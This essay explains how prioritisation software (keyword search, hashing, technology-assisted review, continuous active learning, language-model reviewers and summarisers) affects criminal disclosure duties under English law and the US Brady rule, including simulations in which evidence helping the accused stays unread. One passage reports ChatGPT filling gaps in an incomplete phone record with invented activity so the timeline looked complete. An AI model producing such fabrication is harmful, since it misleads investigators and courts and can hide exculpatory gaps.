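# Human evaluation of evidence when software prioritises it in criminal cases

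## What must investigators, prosecutors and courts do with evidence?

Criminal investigators gather far more material than any court will see. They keep what may matter, prosecutors choose from it what to present at trial, and the defence receives part of what is left. When most material was on paper, somebody could usually read all of it. In many cases that is no longer possible, because phones, laptops and cloud accounts hold too much. Police forces and prosecutors now use prioritisation tools, meaning software that ranks, filters, flags or summarises case material and so determines what a person examines first or at all. The legal duties still fall on people, and legislators and judges wrote many of them for paper records.

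In England and Wales those duties grew out of miscarriages of justice. Judith Ward spent eighteen years in prison for terrorist bombings before the Court of Appeal overturned her convictions in 1992; the prosecution had failed to disclose important parts of the forensic evidence. Fisher (2025), in *Disclosure in the Digital Age*, the report of an independent review for the government, counts her case among those that led to the UK Parliament's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996*, which sets out what the prosecution must give the defence. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020), made under the Act, governs how police officers record material, keep it and pass it to prosecutors.

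### One phone, five tasks

Five separate tasks lie between the seizure of a phone and a verdict.

| Task | Who performs it in England and Wales | What that person works from |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing lines of inquiry that point towards and away from the suspect | Investigator, under the officer in charge | Whatever the police hold or could reasonably obtain |
| Identifying relevant material | Investigator, officer in charge and disclosure officer | What the police have gathered |
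| Deciding whether to charge | Prosecutor, or the police in some minor cases | The case file, the lists of other material and the items the police have flagged |
| Disclosing what helps the defence | Prosecutor, relying on the disclosure officer | Those lists, the flagged items and anything else the prosecutor asks to inspect |
| Weighing the evidence | Magistrates, or a jury in the Crown Court | What the two sides present at trial |

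The amount of available material mostly shrinks from one row to the next, so an item that somebody overlooks early has few chances to be considered later.

In an invented case, police arrest a man on suspicion of supplying cocaine and seize his phone, which holds 60,000 messages. About 200 arrange sales. A dozen others, in a different app, suggest that his cousin had borrowed the phone on the weekends in question.

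Investigators must pursue evidence that points away from the suspect as well as towards him. Section 23 of the Act requires a code to ensure that they pursue "all reasonable lines of inquiry", and the UK Ministry of Justice's Code includes lines that point away from the suspect. The investigator decides what is reasonable, with a prosecutor's help if necessary. Under the *Disclosure Manual* of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most public prosecutions, this depends on the facts and issues of the case, including any defence the suspect has raised, and on what the officer expects to find. If the man says in interview that his cousin had the phone, the officer has an obvious reason to check the messages between the two men and the phone's location data. If he says nothing, the dozen messages may be the only sign of that line of inquiry, and the officer has to come across them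 without knowing to look.

English law defines relevance very broadly. Under the Ministry of Justice's Code, an item may be relevant if an officer thinks it has some bearing on the suspected offence, on anyone the police are investigating or on the surrounding events, unless it could not affect the case at all. Even a message about a football match can be relevant if the dispute is about who was holding the phone that afternoon. Lord Justice Gross, who reviewed the regime in 2011, thought this broad definition placed a significant burden on investigators, as Fisher recounts, but he did not recommend changing the Act. Officers must record and retain all relevant material, which under the Code often includes negative information, such as a neighbour's report of seeing nothing unusual.

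The two hundred messages about sales will then become evidence. The other relevant material is called unused material, which the prosecution does not expect to rely on at trial. A disclosure officer, who in a small case may also be the investigator, must examine what the police have retained and list the unused material on a schedule. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the government's response to Fisher, describes two such schedules. The first, commonly called the MG6C, ordinarily goes to the defence. The defence does not see the second, the MG6D, which lists sensitive items such as those that would identify an informant.

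Each entry in a schedule must give the prosecutor enough detail to decide whether to inspect the item. Where listing items separately would be disproportionate, the Ministry of Justice's Code allows the officer to list material in blocks, by quantity and generic title, so that "58,000 personal messages" might be a single line. But the officer must still individually describe anything in the block that might help the defence, which means a person or software must first have found it. The disclosure officer finally certifies that all relevant material retained and made available has gone to the prosecutor, "to the best of their knowledge and belief". People have made mistakes at this stage even when software played no part. In 2021 the trial of two directors over fraud allegations involving the outsourcing company Serco collapsed within about a month. According to the later review that Fisher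 summarises, staff at the Serious Fraud Office had identified disclosable items but scheduled them too poorly for the prosecution's own barristers to recognise them.

The CPS usually decides whether to charge, though the police may charge some less serious offences themselves, such as shoplifting. In a contested case the prosecutor receives the evidence and the schedules, and can send the file back with a list of further inquiries. Under the CPS's *Disclosure Manual* (2018), a prosecutor applying the evidential part of the charging test also considers whether any material outside the evidence might affect its strength. In the invented case, the prosecutor would consider the dozen messages about the cousin only if the disclosure officer has flagged them or the prosecutor reads the schedule and asks about them.

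A charge triggers the statutory duty of disclosure. ("Disclosure" here means giving material to the accused; the Code calls it revealing when the police pass material to the prosecutor.) Under section 3 of the Act, the prosecutor must disclose any remaining prosecution material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution case or of assisting the defence, or state in writing that there is none. When the UK Parliament first enacted this disclosure test, it covered material that might undermine the case "in the prosecutor's opinion". An amendment in force since 2005 changed the test in the defendant's favour. It made the test objective by removing the reference to opinion, and it added material that assists the defence. Fisher still met officers who were unsure whether the test was objective.

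The threshold for disclosure is low. Material qualifies if it could support a line of cross-examination, and in a 2021 bribery appeal, *R v Akle*, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors should resolve their doubts in favour of the defence. The dozen messages easily meet it. The prosecution keeps unused material that is neutral or would only hurt the accused. Fisher considered giving the defence access to everything but rejected the idea, partly because it would require changes to data protection law and a large increase in public spending.

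The prosecutor's duty to disclose continues after the first batch of material, until the verdict. In the Crown Court the defendant must serve a statement of his defence. If he says in it that his cousin had the phone, for example, the disclosure officer must review the retained material again in light of that claim. A defendant who has served his statement can also ask the judge to order disclosure, but he needs reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution holds something it should have given him. This is hard to show when the item is listed only as part of a block entry.

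The prosecution of Liam Allan shows how much this step can affect a case. Prosecutors had charged Allan, a student, with twelve counts of rape and sexual assault. The trial collapsed in 2017 when the court ordered the police to hand over a disk of 40,000 messages that they had held all along. Some of the messages showed the complainant repeatedly asking for casual sex. Fisher calls them critical and says Allan faced a sentence of around twelve years.

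Weighing the evidence is the last step. Magistrates' courts deal with about 95% of criminal cases, and in them magistrates or a single district judge decide both law and fact. In the Crown Court, a judge rules on the law, including what evidence the jury may hear, and the jury decides whether it is sure of guilt. Neither magistrates nor jurors go through the phone. They hear the messages that the prosecution has chosen and those that the defence has received and decided to use. If nobody found the dozen messages in the invented case, the jury would misunderstand what happened, even if it weighed its evidence conscientiously.

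### The American rule and court-led systems

The US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors violate the constitutional right to due process if they withhold favourable evidence that the defence has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment, whether they act in good faith or bad. John Brady and Donald Boblit had taken part in a robbery in which a man died. At his trial, Brady admitted his part but said that Boblit had done the killing, and his lawyer conceded first-degree murder and asked the jury only to spare Brady's life. The lawyer had asked for Boblit's statements before the trial, and the prosecution gave him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after he had been convicted, sentenced to death and lost an appeal. He won a new hearing on his sentence but not on his guilt, because the statement could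 not have changed the murder verdict.

Later decisions extended *Brady* to evidence that discredits a prosecution witness (*Giglio v. United States*, 1972) and made the prosecutor responsible for favourable evidence that only the police knew about (*Kyles v. Whitley*, 1995). The defence need not have asked for the evidence. But it must be material, which since *United States v. Bagley* in 1985 has meant a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result. This standard is harder to meet than the English one and awkward to apply before trial, because the prosecutor has to guess how an item would affect the result. *Brady* also requires no schedule, so the constitutional minimum gives the defence no list from which to notice that something is missing. Discovery rules and statutes in many American jurisdictions go further, and some require the prosecution to open its file.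 The prosecutors in *Brady* knew about the statement and held it back, but good faith is irrelevant to the rule. This matters for software because the rule applies equally to a prosecutor who never noticed the evidence.

In England and the United States, the two sides gather and present the evidence, and the court decides on what they put before it. Much of continental Europe gives the court itself a duty to establish the facts. In Germany the trial court must, on its own initiative, take evidence on everything that matters for its decision, and the prosecutor must investigate exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. In France an investigating judge directs the inquiry in the most serious cases and looks for evidence on both sides. These systems centre on a case file, which police and prosecutors (or the investigating judge) compile. The defence can normally inspect the file,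 and the presiding judge uses it to prepare the trial. A judge who finds a gap can order further inquiries without waiting for a party to complain. This protects against a one-sided selection, but only if the file contains some trace of what is missing. If twelve messages were left on the phone, a German judge may be as unaware of them as an English jury. The contrast between the systems is also less sharp than it may seem, since an English investigator must look for evidence on both sides too.

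### How much material there is

Volume is the main argument for letting software choose. *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, a Home Office announcement of July 2026, put the average fraud case at over four million documents. It gave no basis for the average, which plausibly fits specialist agencies' investigations better than ordinary card and online fraud. If the figure is right, reading everything is impractical, since one officer spending thirty seconds on each document would need about nineteen working years. According to Fisher, the largest case on the Serious Fraud Office's system holds 48 million documents. Digital devices have changed small cases as well. Fisher cites an estimate of 7.4 devices in the average home. The Home Office reports that around 20,000 devices may be awaiting police analysis at any time, so these cases are delayed before anyone can start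 reading.

The burden on police time is real, but nobody has measured it well. The Home Office cites an estimate of roughly 532,000 police hours in 2022/23, but this covers only disclosure work and file-building in cases where the CPS later decided on no further action. The total for all cases must be higher, and Fisher found that the lack of such data limited his whole review. His own figure, 306 officers spending all their working hours in 2023 on cases that ended with the CPS, looks like much the same estimate in other units, since dividing the hours by the officers gives about 1,740 hours each. The Home Office also claimed that officers must write a summary of every file that could be relevant, but the Code already permits block listing.

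In the same month, the government of the day promised to amend the Code so that officers and prosecutors could use technology to find relevant and disclosable material. That government has since left office, but whatever happens to its promise, such tools will affect the five tasks differently. Jurors have always worked from evidence that other people selected, and the law has safeguards for this. An investigator looking for a line of inquiry that nobody has suggested depends much more on what they happen to see. Which of the five tasks can a person properly perform using material selected by software?

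## How does software decide which evidence a person sees first?

Which evidence a person sees first depends partly on how the software selects it. A keyword search and a language model can both narrow the messages on a phone to a few hundred, but they will leave out different ones. Investigators often use several tools in sequence, and a later tool cannot recover what an earlier one removed.

### Matching and classifying

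Keyword searching is the simplest method. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Future Of Disclosure* (2025), a law firm's summary of Fisher's findings on technology, reports that most law enforcement agencies use review platforms with word searches and date filters. A search returns only the files that contain the chosen words. In the invented cocaine case, a search for common slang would find many of the 200 messages arranging sales, but not a voice note, a photographed price list or a code word the officer did not know. It would find the dozen messages about the cousin only if somebody had searched for him.

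In file-fingerprint matching, software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the entire contents of each file and checks it against the hashes of known files. UK police use this method with the Child Abuse Image Database, a national collection of images that officers have already identified. A match is very reliable, but changing one pixel changes an ordinary hash completely. Some systems use fingerprints that still match after an image is resized or compressed, but even these cannot match a new photograph to anything on the list.

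Image and video classifiers can flag new material. Developers train them on labelled examples to estimate whether a picture shows, for example, a weapon or a child being abused. In 2019 UK ministers announced a classifier for the same database, to help officers grade the severity of images. A classifier has only the categories its developers gave it, so one built to find drugs and weapons would not flag a photo of the cousin holding the phone at a family party. Somebody also has to set the minimum score at which the software flags an image. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

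Software can even rank whole devices before anyone examines what is on them, so an error can lead investigators to miss an entire phone. *SoK* (Du, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2020), a survey of artificial intelligence in digital forensics, describes a study of mobile phones from a real child abuse investigation. The researchers classified each phone using features such as its model, the calls made on it and the number of photos it held. Follow-up work reported 99% accuracy, but its data on child exploitation came from only 23 phones. A single mistake among 23 phones changes the accuracy by more than four percentage points, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform in another case.

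### Continuous active learning, step by step

In technology-assisted review (TAR), people label some documents and the software ranks the rest by how closely they resemble the labelled ones. Civil litigators adopted it first, and a US federal judge approved its use in 2012. The Serious Fraud Office now uses a TAR product, OpenText Axcelerate, to rank files by likely relevance. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that US prosecutors regularly rely on such tools and cites a Justice Department assessment of one, RelativityOne.

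In TAR 1.0, an older form of technology-assisted review, experts label a training set and the software learns only from that set. The experts also label a separate random sample, not used in training, and compare the software's predictions with their own labels. Once the predictions are good enough, training ends and the ranking stays fixed. Continuous active learning (CAL) instead updates the ranking for as long as people keep reviewing. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe both methods in a guide to document review, part of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026).

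1. The case team chooses the collection. It may remove duplicates, apply date limits or run a keyword search first. The software never ranks a document that the team leaves out here.
2. Reviewers label a first batch. They can draw it at random or pick documents that they already know to be important. A random batch also gives a first estimate of how much relevant material there is.
3. Each label is a yes or a no, and somebody has to define "yes". It could mean that a document helps the prosecution, that it is relevant in the Code's broad sense or that it might meet the disclosure test.
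4. The software retrains on the labels. In a common version it gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word tends to appear in documents marked "yes" and negative if it tends to appear in the others. It adds up the weights of the words in an unread document to get a score, s, and converts the score into an estimated probability of relevance, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
5. The software ranks all the unread documents again and puts the highest-scoring ones in the next batch. The team usually chooses the batch size. With batches of 1,000, reviewers may spend hours following a ranking that their first fifty labels would have changed. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, had their software retrain after every label. Some tools also mix in random documents, so that early labels do not steer the review away from a whole subject.
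6. Reviewers label the new batch, and the cycle repeats until the team decides to stop, usually because new batches contain little that is relevant. Guruli (2026), in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, advises teams to set benchmarks for this in advance, since otherwise they may stop too soon or carry on long after it is worthwhile.

How people define "yes" when marking documents probably matters most in a criminal case, because the software cannot assess legal relevance and can only find documents that resemble the ones marked. If officers mark only messages about sales, the dozen messages about the cousin may rank low even though nobody has judged them unimportant.

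Ranking alone excludes nothing, because an officer who works down the whole list will eventually read every document. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Fisher's account of the Serious Fraud Office's tool appears to assume that officers will do this. Companies often set a cut-off and read nothing ranked below it. Choosing the cut-off is hard because a run of irrelevant batches may mean that the team has found nearly all the relevant documents, or that the remaining ones look different from those it has found. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend sampling low-ranked documents from time to time.

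Agencies can also use the ranking to check officers' decisions. If an officer has marked a file as irrelevant but the software gives it a high score, the platform flags it for a second look. This catches some mistakes, but probably not ones the officer made consistently, because the software learned from the same officer's labels.

### Language models as reviewers

When a team uses a language model, it writes a description of the case and what counts as relevant, and the model applies that description to one document at a time. In *Beyond the Bar*, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this in a live legal matter by giving GPT-4 the sort of protocol that senior lawyers already write for human reviewers. A newer commercial tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, scores each document from 0 to 4 and can add an explanation with citations. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that such an explanation may not reflect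 how the model reached its decision.

A team that uses a language model does not have to label thousands of documents first. It still has to define what counts as "yes" in its instructions, and it needs a policy for documents the model classifies as borderline.

Hartline and colleagues expect language models to supplement CAL for the foreseeable future, not replace it. Some civil litigators have already gone further. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a Californian case in which the company narrowed its documents using 25 search terms. It then let aiR make the final decisions about which were responsive, the civil litigators' term for documents that fall within a request. People checked samples of the results.

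When search terms filter the documents before a model does, the losses compound. If the search terms captured 80% of the relevant documents and the model found 90% of those, the whole process would find 72%. Checking only the documents the model rejected would miss the relevant ones that the search terms had already excluded, so the process would appear to find 90%.

### Recall, precision and the discard pile

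Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant, and reviewers stop after reading 60,000 and finding 8,000 relevant ones. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the reviewers found, is 80%. Precision, the share of reviewed documents that were relevant, is 8,000 out of 60,000, or 13.3%. The discard pile is the 940,000 documents that nobody reads because the software ranked them too low, and it contains the other 2,000 relevant documents. The elusion rate, the share of the discard pile that is relevant, is therefore about 0.21%.

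The review missed a fifth of the relevant material, yet its elusion rate looks excellent, mainly because relevant documents were rare to begin with. If reviewers had picked their 60,000 documents at random, they would have found only about 600 of the 10,000 relevant ones, and the elusion rate would still have been just 1%.

In a real case, nobody knows that there are 10,000 relevant documents to find. The team has to estimate how many it missed, commonly with an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the discard pile. If a sample of 1,500 contains three relevant documents, the best estimate is that the whole pile holds 1,880 of them, which would put recall at 81%. But with only three found, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 400 to 5,500 missed documents, so recall could plausibly be anywhere between 59% and 95%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but people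 would have to read more documents.

Recall also counts every relevant document equally. If the only relevant messages in the cocaine case were the 200 about sales and the dozen about the cousin, a review that found all the sales messages but none about the cousin would have a recall of 94%.

### How accurate are people, TAR and language models?

The measurements that follow come from civil and regulatory material, not criminal investigations. This is a serious gap because a company's emails differ from the contents of a suspect's phone in language and format.

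Ahmadia and colleagues cite research from 2011 in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. It would therefore be unfair to compare software with a person who finds every relevant document.

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, of the law firm Redgrave, report a test of aiR in the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy. They took 1,600 emails and other documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Lawyers wrote instructions for the tool and refined them on two batches of fifty documents. Two attorneys who had led the original review then split the sample between them, read it again and judged 559 documents responsive. The tool had marked 554 as responsive, 469 of them correctly, for a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%. When the researchers also counted the 368 documents aiR had marked as borderline,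 recall rose to 96.2% and precision fell to 58.4%.

Over a third of this sample was relevant, compared with 1% in the example above. Precision tends to fall when relevant documents are rarer, because there are more irrelevant ones to mark wrongly. In the Redgrave sample, aiR wrongly marked about 8% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. At the same error rates, it would correctly mark 8,400 documents in the collection of a million and wrongly mark about 81,000, a precision of roughly 9%. This estimate may be too low, because much of a large collection is easy to reject as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman point to TAR tests from 2009 on 569,034 emails, in which precision ranged from 67% to 88% although at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant to any one topic.

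The tool could also work only with the text it could extract. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues excluded about 6% of the documents at the start because they contained no text, too little or too much. On one issue, which concerned only the year 2023, aiR found every relevant document, but only 18% of the documents it marked were relevant, largely because it could not use their dates. It did badly with spreadsheets. The team gave up using it to sort a set of industry working papers by issue, partly because the extracted text did not show which boxes were ticked.

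These weaknesses matter for messages from phones, because the meaning of "yes, Saturday" depends on the date, the sender and the message before it. As far as the researchers knew, the tool used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Current models are much more capable, but they would still have this problem if the tool did not give them the date.

Redgrave's second study, published in June 2026, compared aiR with people who used TAR on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. A team of 24 reviewers worked through the documents with Relativity's active learning software, while aiR labelled the same documents from instructions. Measured against an independent expert's judgments, aiR found 88% of the responsive documents and the human team found 64%. Precision was lower for aiR, at 29% against 39%. In *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on the study, Cameron expected software vendors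 to start advertising the recall figures within days. The expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive, so the whole difference in recall rests on 17 documents.

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data and argue that the study judged the two methods by different rules. A document counted for the human team only if the software had ranked it highly and a reviewer had then marked it responsive, whereas aiR's choices counted without any human check. The reviewers also differed from the expert on what was responsive. They rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and no ranking could have recovered those. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same rule to both methods, aiR's advantage disappeared.

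| Documents that count as found | Recall with aiR | Recall with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the software selected and a reviewer marked responsive | 59.5% | 64% |
| All those that the software selected | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% figure is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers had read 34,409 documents in ranked order, about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that handling every document this way would probably cost too much. Their more useful result is that a version of CAL trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels roughly matched aiR. This version also let the user choose any balance between recall and precision, while aiR offered only two workable settings.

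Neither side is neutral. Cormack and Grossman did much of the research behind CAL, and Keeling presented the study's lessons in *Results Are In*, on the website of Relativity, which sells aiR. Still, the reanalysis is persuasive on its main point, because it uses Redgrave's own data and the original comparison plainly applied different rules to the two methods. They seem to have performed about equally well in one dispute. Even that result may overstate the language model's ability, because its training data may have included some of the extensive news coverage of the opioid litigation, an advantage it would not have when reviewing a drug dealer's phone.

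Disagreement between reviewers limits all these figures. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers marked responsive by the number that at least one of them did. The Redgrave reviewers and the expert scored 0.32. Earlier studies found between 0.16 and 0.35 for pairs of professional reviewers, and 0.60 to 0.81 for an archivist who repeated his own work. A recall of 88% therefore means finding 88% of the documents that one expert would have picked. The English disclosure test is objective in law, but the people who label documents for the software will also disagree about which ones meet it.

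### What a summary leaves out

Some tools describe documents instead of ranking them. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, has piloted software that reads documents and writes the descriptions for a schedule of unused material. In July 2026 the Home Office planned to test technology-assisted schedules in phases, with human oversight, before any wider use.

Evidence missed by a summary is harder to detect than evidence missed by a ranking. After a ranking, an unread message stays in the discard pile, where somebody can sample it or go back to it when the defence raises a new point. With a summary, the officer reads the summary instead of the document. Suppose the software describes a long chat between the suspect and his cousin as a conversation about football and weekend plans. The description is accurate, but it omits one line in which the cousin promises to bring the phone back on Monday. The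 officer records the chat as reviewed, so it never enters the discard pile and an elusion test would not sample it. Somebody would have to read the original to find the missing line.

Recall is also difficult to define for a summary, because someone must first list the facts it should contain, and that list depends on what is in dispute. The line about the phone looks trivial until someone suggests that the cousin was using it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Fisher worried that a model might miss important facts that a person with wider knowledge of the case would pick out. Some agencies already use plainer "metadata schedules", which list details such as each document's author, date and recipients. These reveal even less about a document's contents, but readers would not mistake them for a description of those contents.

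Language models can also invent material that may hide gaps in the evidence. Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026), in *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, asked ChatGPT to reconstruct a user's activity from incomplete copies of an Android phone's memory. ChatGPT filled the missing periods with invented activity, so the timeline looked complete, whereas human investigators marked the gaps. The whole study covered only 20 cases or prompts, so it is evidence that this can happen, but it doesn't establish how often.

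When a team uses both summaries and rankings, an omission in a summary can affect the ranking. Hartline and colleagues note that some software lets reviewers label a document after reading only a model's summary of it. A reviewer who saw only the summary of the cousins' chat would reasonably mark the chat as irrelevant. CAL would then learn from that label and give lower scores to similar messages, including others about who had the phone.

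## Can ranking leave evidence that helps the accused unread?

Ranking can find nearly all the evidence of guilt and still leave evidence that helps the accused unread, because incriminating documents tend to resemble one another. Hartline and colleagues give the example of emails about a crime that share a code word, a narrow range of dates and the same few senders. Once a reviewer marks one of them, a learning tool ranks the others highly. An alibi, a sign that somebody else did it or proof of a witness's bias may come from different people at different times. They may share no words with the evidence of guilt or with each other, so finding one may not help the software find the others.

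In the invented cocaine case, officers have marked messages about sales as relevant and family chat as irrelevant. The software has given "gram" a weight of +3, "Saturday" +1 and "mum" −2. A message reading "one gram Saturday" scores 4, which converts to a 98% probability of relevance. The cousin's message, "I'll leave your phone at your mum's", scores −2, or 12%, because its only weighted word is typical of family chat. If the officers stop reading before they reach it, they will never label it, so it will not change the weights.

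### What the simulations found

Hartline and colleagues studied the problem using artificial data. They built four sets of 1,600 points on a flat plane. Each point represents a document, and points close together represent similar documents. Two of the sets contain 500 incriminating documents, 1,000 irrelevant ones and 100 covered by the *Brady* rule. A third set has only 10 Brady documents, and the last has 100 in three scattered clusters.

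The researchers then ran CAL on each set, mostly with a linear classifier, which draws the straight line that best separates the documents marked "yes" from those marked "no". The next batch consists of the documents furthest on the "yes" side. The word weights above work the same way, but with a dimension for each word. A combined search looks for incriminating documents and Brady material in a single run, while separate searches use one run for each.

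| Simulation | Evidence | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One line can separate all the useful documents from the irrelevant ones | Combined, with only incriminating documents marked "yes" | Brady documents stay unread |
| S2 | As in S1 | Combined, with both kinds marked "yes" | Finds both kinds, but Brady documents more slowly |
| S3 | Only 10 Brady documents | Combined | Finds no Brady documents |
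| S4 | As in S3 | Separate | Finds the Brady documents once random selection turns up the first |
| S5 | No single line can separate the useful documents from the irrelevant ones | Combined | Finds all the incriminating documents well before the Brady documents, and reviewers read many irrelevant ones |
| S6 | As in S5 | Combined, with a multicalibrated classifier | Finds the Brady documents first, but reviewers read many irrelevant ones |
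| S7 | As in S5 | Separate | Finds both kinds, completing the smaller Brady set first |
| S8 | Brady documents in three scattered clusters | Separate | Finds all the Brady documents only if reviewers read many irrelevant ones |
| S9 | As in S8 | Combined, with a multicalibrated classifier | Finds Brady documents, but progress stalls part of the way through |
| S10 | As in S5 | Combined, with a support vector machine | Much the same as S2 |
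| S11 | As in S8 | Combined, with a support vector machine | Much the same as S2 |

Hartline and colleagues report these results as curves and descriptions, without recall percentages, so the simulations show which choices help and which do harm but give little idea of how large the effect would be in a real case.

S1 is the most worrying result because the data were easy to classify, as a single line could have separated every useful document from the irrelevant ones. But reviewers had marked only incriminating documents "yes", and the Brady cluster lay closer to the irrelevant documents than to the incriminating ones, so it stayed near the bottom of the ranking. In S2, reviewers also marked Brady documents "yes" whenever they came across them, which was enough to solve the problem.

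It was not enough in S3, where Brady documents were rare. The search began with a random batch. If that batch held 100 documents, reviewers would expect about 31 incriminating ones but would have a 52% chance of seeing none of the ten Brady documents. If they saw none, the software would choose later batches using only the incriminating documents as examples.

In S5 the irrelevant documents lay roughly between the incriminating documents and the Brady documents. The combined search found all the incriminating documents while most of the Brady documents were still unread. A team could easily stop at that point, believing it had finished.

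### Should prosecutors search twice?

A separate search for Brady material has its own examples and stopping point, so it does not end just because the evidence of guilt has run out. To compare separate searches fairly with a combined one, Hartline and colleagues alternated between the two separate rankings and drew less often from whichever kept producing irrelevant documents. They recommend that prosecutors always search for Brady material separately.

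The second search still needs an example message to start from. On the invented phone, a random batch of 1,000 messages out of 60,000 would have only an 18% chance of containing any of the dozen messages about the cousin. Officers could instead start from a message found by searching for the cousin's name, or write an imaginary message for the software to match. Either way, somebody must already have thought of the cousin. Hartline and colleagues accept that prosecutors who do not know the defence case are worse at recognising Brady material, and a second search does not solve this problem.

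A language model might help, because a team does not need an example to ask it for signs that somebody else had the phone. But instructions that described only drug dealing would probably bring back the original problem. The simulations covered only CAL, so they do not show how well a language model would do.

In the United States, a second search may not always be lawful. Officers with a warrant often seize a whole hard drive, and the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which restricts searches, may prevent them from searching data the warrant does not cover. Hartline and colleagues argue that courts should at least let reviewers mark Brady material "yes" when they come across it while separating the data the warrant covers from the rest. They recommend multicalibrated classifiers partly for these cases, where the first search also has to find Brady material.

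A classifier is calibrated if, among the documents to which it gives a 30% probability of relevance, about 30% are relevant, and likewise for every other probability. Multicalibration requires this to hold within many subgroups as well as overall. The version in the simulations starts with all the documents in one group. It looks for a straight line that splits the group into parts with clearly different shares of "yes" documents, then keeps splitting the parts. If there are too many groups, it merges those with similar shares. The next batch comes from the groups with the highest shares, so a small cluster of Brady documents can rank highly even if it looks nothing like the evidence of guilt.

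Hartline and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this method. It assumes that the useful documents form *k* clusters and that a straight line can separate each cluster from the irrelevant documents. If the software keeps splitting groups until no line has a covariance with the labels of more than 4ε(1 − ε)/*k*, then calling each group "useful" or "irrelevant" according to its majority will misclassify at most a share ε of the labelled documents. This limits only the total error, so it is weak protection for rare evidence. With ε set at 1%, the software could meet the guarantee and still misclassify all ten Brady documents in the rare data set, because they make up 0.6% of it. Hartline and colleagues did not test multicalibration on that set.

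Multicalibration also made reviewers read many irrelevant documents. A support vector machine, a much older method, avoided this in simulations S10 and S11. It calculates extra dimensions from the existing ones, and a flat boundary in the larger space may separate documents that no straight line on the original plane could. This worked because the extra dimensions separated the simulated data, which might not happen in a real case. Still, the results support choosing flexible software in general more strongly than choosing multicalibration in particular.

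The simulations used no real case data or commercial tool, and Hartline and colleagues do not estimate how often the problem occurs. They left out cases in which Brady material closely resembles the incriminating evidence, since ranking poses little risk there. They are also less sure about S5 to S9 than about the earlier results. Real review software works with thousands of dimensions, where documents are often easier to separate than in two, and when they are separable, searching twice brings less benefit. Poor labelling and rarity should cause trouble whatever the number of dimensions.

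Hartline and colleagues justify acting on this evidence now because their precautions take little effort. This is convincing for labelling, which takes almost no work. A second search takes more, since people have to read what it finds, and S8 suggests that they could have to read a lot if the evidence is scattered. But in a case where reviewers already expect to read 60,000 documents, reading a few thousand more seems reasonable for a search for evidence that helps the defence.

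### Recall, sampling and rare evidence

Overall recall can be high even when most of the exculpatory documents go unread. In the earlier example of a million documents, reviewers read 60,000 and found 8,000 of the 10,000 relevant ones, leaving 940,000 in the discard pile. Suppose that 40 of the relevant documents are exculpatory and that 30 of them are in the discard pile. Overall recall is still 80%, but exculpatory recall is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Finding the other 30 would raise overall recall only to 80.3%. A court that heard only the overall figure would therefore learn almost nothing about how many exculpatory documents were missed.

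A random check of the discard pile would probably miss the problem too. If reviewers draw 1,500 documents, each of the 30 has a chance of 1,500 in 940,000, or about 0.16%, of being among them. The chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1,500/940,000)^30 ≈ 4.7%

So about 19 times out of 20, the reviewers would see no exculpatory documents at all. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need a sample of *n* documents, where (1 − *n*/940,000)^30 = 0.05. This gives:

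*n* = 940,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/30)) ≈ 89,300

That is about one and a half times as many documents as they read in the original review. One person spending thirty seconds on each would need roughly 20 working weeks. On average, the sample would contain only about three of the 30, and the reader would still have to recognise them.

If reviewers check a random sample of 1,500 documents and find nothing exculpatory, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.2% of the pile is exculpatory, but that could still be nearly 1,900 documents. Random sampling is therefore a poor safeguard against missing rare evidence, though it is a reasonable way to estimate overall recall.

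Sampling works better when reviewers sample where the evidence is likely to be. Suppose 20,000 of the discarded documents contain names and dates connected with a possible alibi, including 20 of the 30. A sample of 1,500 of these would have a 79% chance of containing at least one of the 20. As with a second search, this helps only if someone has an idea of what the defence might be.

### Missing search results at the Serious Fraud Office

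Documents can also go missing before ranking begins, because a search doesn't find them or the software doesn't load them properly. This has happened repeatedly at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

In 2009 the SFO adopted a review platform called Autonomy Introspect. As the SFO had set it up, a search for a word missed any instance followed by a full stop or colon, unless the search included that punctuation mark or a wildcard. Houssemayne du Boulay, a defence solicitor, points out in the *Law Gazette* that a search for "bribe" would not have returned a document reading "I have paid a bribe."

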